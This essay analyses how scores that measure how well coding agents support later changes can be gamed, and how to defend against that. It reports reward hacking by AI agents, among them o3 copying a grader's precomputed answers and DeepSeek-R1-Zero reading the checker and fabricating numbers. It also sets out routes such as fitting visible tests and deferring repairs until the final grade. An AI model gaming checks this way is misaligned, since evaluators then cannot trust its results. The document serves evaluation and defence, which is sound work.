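Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, each of which can affect a future-modification score.

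Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 50 percent on later changes, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each measured score. On average, the top-scoring agent will score about 59 percent, but only about 50 percent when tested on new chains of changes.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection for a score leads to cases unlike those used to validate it. Up to a point, splitting a program into more components may make it easier for agents to extend and easier to maintain. An evaluator who keeps selecting for the score could pass that point and end up with hundreds of tiny components that human reviewers can't follow.

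Causal Goodhart occurs when the score correlates with the outcome only because something else affects both. For example, programs from easy projects tend to have high scores and low maintenance costs. If the evaluator allows more time for the later changes, the scores rise but the maintenance costs stay the same.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who knows about the score and has a different goal. A company that sells a coding agent could train it on the histories of the projects in a benchmark. The agent's score would then rise even if its designs did not improve.

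### The case against optimizing a proxy

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes a more general argument, based on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The model describes a situation as a list of features, each of which uses part of a limited budget. True value can depend on all of the features, but the proxy depends on only some. Anyone who maximizes the proxy completely will drive every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. If one of those features were still above that level, they could reduce it, use the freed budget to increase a feature the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

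Maximizing an incomplete score doesn't always make things worse. Suppose a score measures how easily agents can extend a program (x) but not how easily people can read it (y). The true value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Neth uses the same numbers for happiness and beauty. Maximizing x alone gives about 4.25 for x and 0 for y, for a total of 4.25. That is worse than where a program started if it had 3 for each (6 in total), but slightly better if it had 2 for each (4 in total).

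Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some feature outside the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that any outcome with this feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leads to an outcome worse than the present one.

The best reply is that an evaluator can use the score for a while, watch the true outcome, and stop or change the score when the outcome gets worse. The argument concerns the end of the process and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. To stop early, the evaluator needs to know only whether the outcome is improving, not by how much. Neth finds this plausible but warns that the direction can be hard to see, because effects may be delayed and other events may also change the outcome. Maintenance costs have both problems, since they take years to appear and depend on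 what users ask for. Stopping early is therefore more realistic for a company that chooses among three agents once a year than for one that trains a model on the score, which could run thousands of training steps before the first maintenance records exist.

The model also assumes that features compete for the same budget, which isn't always true of code. Trivedi and Schmitt found signs that agents use fewer tokens on cleaner code. If so, optimizing for agents would preserve some readability.

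### Six routes to a higher score

| Route | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the project's real future | Early code contains names or features that the project added only later | Remove later history from the environment, and use new or private tasks |
| Building features before anyone requests them | Tests for a later task pass before work on it begins | Run those tests first, and report the cost of the early work |
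| Fitting visible tests | Visible tests pass, but hidden tests of the same behaviour fail | Keep the tests that decide the grade out of the agent's reach, and vary their inputs |
| Postponing work | Little progress early, then a jump in the rounds with the most weight | Grade separate tasks as they fall due, and report every round |
| Repairing everything just before the final grade | Tests fail during the chain but pass at the end | Grade after every task, and don't reveal the length of the chain |
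| Training on the score | Results improve on familiar types of task but not on new ones | Hold back whole projects and types of task |

None of these signs proves intent, and several also have innocent explanations.

### Knowing the real future

A model may have read a public project's later history during training. Only one of the 4,404 distinct requests in BOBA-Bench is more recent than the earliest training cutoff that Cuadron and Gupta compared. They tested the models' memory by showing each model the first 40 percent of a block of code from a developer's change and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2 percent of the sampled blocks almost word for word, Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1 percent, and Claude Opus 5 reproduced 14.1 percent. The other seven models each reproduced between 0.7 and 4.9 percent.

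The three models did not measurably benefit from this. The table compares each one's completion rate on projects where it had reproduced some code with its rate on the other projects:

| Model | Projects with reproduced code | Difference in chains completed (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |

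Opus 5.5 also seemed to make little use of what it had memorized. It had reproduced 27 blocks exactly, but its own solutions to the corresponding requests contained, on average, only 20 percent of the lines in those blocks.

The intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a substantial benefit, especially for Opus 5. The test also covers only exact wording. A model that remembers only that a project later changed its database could prepare for the change without reproducing any of the code. This kind of memory matters more for a score meant to reflect early design. There is good evidence that models remember the code, but it is still unclear whether this improves their early decisions.

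An evaluator could test whether an agent knew a project's later changes in advance by extending the same early programs in two ways, once with the real changes and once with an invented series of similar ones. If one agent's programs do better than another's only on the real changes, the first agent may have known about them.

A model may also have seen the developers' code in training, and remembering it could favour that code in a paired comparison. Pan and colleagues reply that this advantage should then also appear when the agent's own code is verified, but they found no disadvantage for the agent's code there. The reply is reasonable, but memory could help the agent's code too. In their data, agents did better when their earlier changes had touched functions that the next task needed. Pan and colleagues note that an agent can't know about this overlap in advance, but an agent that remembers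 the project's history might.

An agent can also learn about later changes from its environment. The original software images for BOBA-Bench contained each project's full history, including the developers' solutions to every later request. Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt the images with only the history up to the starting point and removed traces of later versions from the installed packages. This hardly makes the test less realistic, because real developers can't see later versions of their project either.

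### Building features before anyone requests them

An agent that guesses what is coming can build it early and pass later tasks with no further work. Pan and colleagues checked for this by running each later task's tests on the agent's code before the agent started the task. Of the 647 later tasks that began from verified code, 10 (1.5 percent) were already solved.

Tasks solved in advance were much more common in BOBA-Bench's comparison of verified code, where 12 to 20 percent of the next requests already passed, depending on the model. The agents had completed up to 14 requests by then, and the requests were larger than SWE-Maintain's tasks, with a median of 73 changed lines in the developers' solution compared with 17. Both differences make it more likely that earlier work covers a later request by accident.

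These figures show that agents sometimes solve tasks in advance, but not that they do so to raise a score. Agents in BOBA-Bench aren't told that more requests will follow. An agent may have written a general function that happened to cover the next case, which is what good design is supposed to achieve, or it may have remembered the project.

It is hard to decide how to count later tasks that ask for a feature the agent has already built. Leaving them out ignores a benefit, since the company gets the feature at no extra cost. Counting them as ordinary successes favours agents that add many features nobody requested. Suppose a user asks for a list of expenses and the agent also adds currencies, monthly reports and bank imports. The agent will pass more of the later tasks, but the first version will cost more to build and contain features the user may never want.

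The fairest solution is probably to report results with and without these tasks, along with the cost of the early work. In BOBA-Bench, leaving them out changed the gap between agents' and developers' code by less than one point for every model. If the two results differ by much more than that, the evaluator should look at what the agent built early.

### Fitting visible tests and other shortcuts

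*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. It covers four kinds of work, including cleaning data and speeding up programs, each divided into six steps. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the answers, and a separate program searches the logs for shortcuts. Shortcut rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have replaced all 13 that Thaman tested.

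In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but it came across a file of the grading system's precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, saw that it only checked for certain numbers, and made up plausible ones. An agent that fits its code to visible tests games its score in much the same way.

Thaman also joined the steps into chains in which each step needs the output of the one before. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, and jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fact that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check for itself, since the grader uses data or limits that the agent can't see.

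The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only five chains per model at each length, so 8.1 percent is about five chains out of 65. Chain length and hidden grading also changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. If the explanation is right, hiding the tests for later tasks could lead agents to take shortcuts, even though hidden tests also make many shortcuts fail.

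When Thaman made the honest solution more laborious but left the available shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent. A poor early design also makes later work more laborious, so it could lead an agent to take shortcuts that then hide the poor design. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to look for shortcuts especially in late tasks.

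Thaman tested simple defences that limited the files agents could read, protected the grading system, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while task success barely changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after). Reading the agents' written reasoning is a less reliable way to catch shortcuts. Among models that show their reasoning, only 72 percent of shortcuts came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

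BOBA-Bench runs its hidden tests in a separate environment that receives only the agent's saved code. Cuadron and Gupta used automatic detectors to search 26,355 runs for attempts to defeat the grading, and also had a sample of the runs judged. They confirmed no successful attempts. They acknowledge that no set of tests can fully prevent a program from recognising particular inputs and treating them differently. Extra hidden tests with different inputs make this less likely to succeed.

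### Postponing or repairing work to suit the grade

At a high gamma, an agent lowers its score very little by postponing work. With gamma at 2, the first ten of 20 rounds account for about 0.1 percent of EvoScore's weight.

An agent could raise its score by postponing work if the evaluator scored each round by its improvement over the previous one. Suppose there are two rounds with weights of 2 and 4. An agent that does half the work in each round scores (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5)/6 = 0.5. An agent that does nothing in the first round and everything in the second scores (2 × 0 + 4 × 1)/6 = 0.67.

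This route is only a possibility so far. BOBA-Bench, SWE-Maintain and the Reward Hacking Benchmark did not test for it. A chain of separate tasks largely prevents it, because unfinished work counts as a failure when the task is due.

Agents sometimes break code and repair it later. BOBA-Bench's main score depends only on whether the final code passes every test. A stricter version also requires that the agent's work on each request pass when submitted and that no passing test later fail. Every model scored 10 to 15 points lower on the stricter version. Something broke in 1,697 of the 2,800 first attempts, and in 360 of those the final code still passed every test.

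These repairs don't look like gaming. The agents didn't know how long the chain was, or even that they were in one, and most repairs came one or two requests after the failure. But an agent that knew which request was the last could leave all its checking until then and still get full marks for a program that had been broken for most of the chain.

The strict score prevents this, but it penalizes a fault that lasts for one request as much as one that is never fixed, so it helps to also report how long faults last. In BOBA-Bench, agents left at least one earlier failure unrepaired at 14 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model.

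### Training on the score

Training a model on a future-modification score could strengthen any habit that raises the score, including all of those above, even if no one intends it. None of the experiments described here trained a model this way, so the danger is still a prediction for these scores. The closest case is the repeated selection in the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Thaman offers some indirect evidence by comparing two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The gap appeared in all four kinds of work, so it is unlikely to be chance. But other parts of the later training also differed, so the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning itself contributed. It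 also can't show what training on a score for later changes would do, because neither model was trained on one.

Anyone who trains on the score should hold back entire projects and types of task, rather than a random tenth of the tasks. Tasks from the same project share code and habits, so a model can do well on a random sample without learning anything general. Having a different agent make the later changes in the final evaluation would also help, because the trained model may have learned to write code that only it can extend easily. Even then, the evaluation would miss anything the tasks don't measure, such as the time people spend reviewing the code.

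### What the defences cost

Developers can normally run a project's old tests before they submit a change. If an evaluator hides those tests, the agent can't see what it has broken, as Pan and colleagues point out about their own benchmark. They advise teams to run the tests of all earlier tasks after every change. A low score under hidden tests may therefore overstate the trouble a well-run team would have with the same agent.

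Agents in BOBA-Bench scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the tests of earlier requests, and Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons. The tests helped agents avoid regressions, and a real developer would have the same feedback. They also revealed names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on, which is partly a leak. The gain was similar from either starting codebase, so showing old tests should do little harm to a comparison of the two. It matters more when the evaluator wants to know how often an agent succeeds overall.

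A reasonable compromise is to reveal each task's tests once the task is over and hide those for current and future tasks. The evaluator can also keep a few extra tests of the old behaviour secret, to catch agents that fit their code to the visible ones.

Private tasks are harder to memorize, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, and similar faults in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years. New tasks also make scores from different years hard to compare. An evaluator can reduce both problems by replacing part of the benchmark each year, publishing the retired tasks, and running a few older agents on the new ones.
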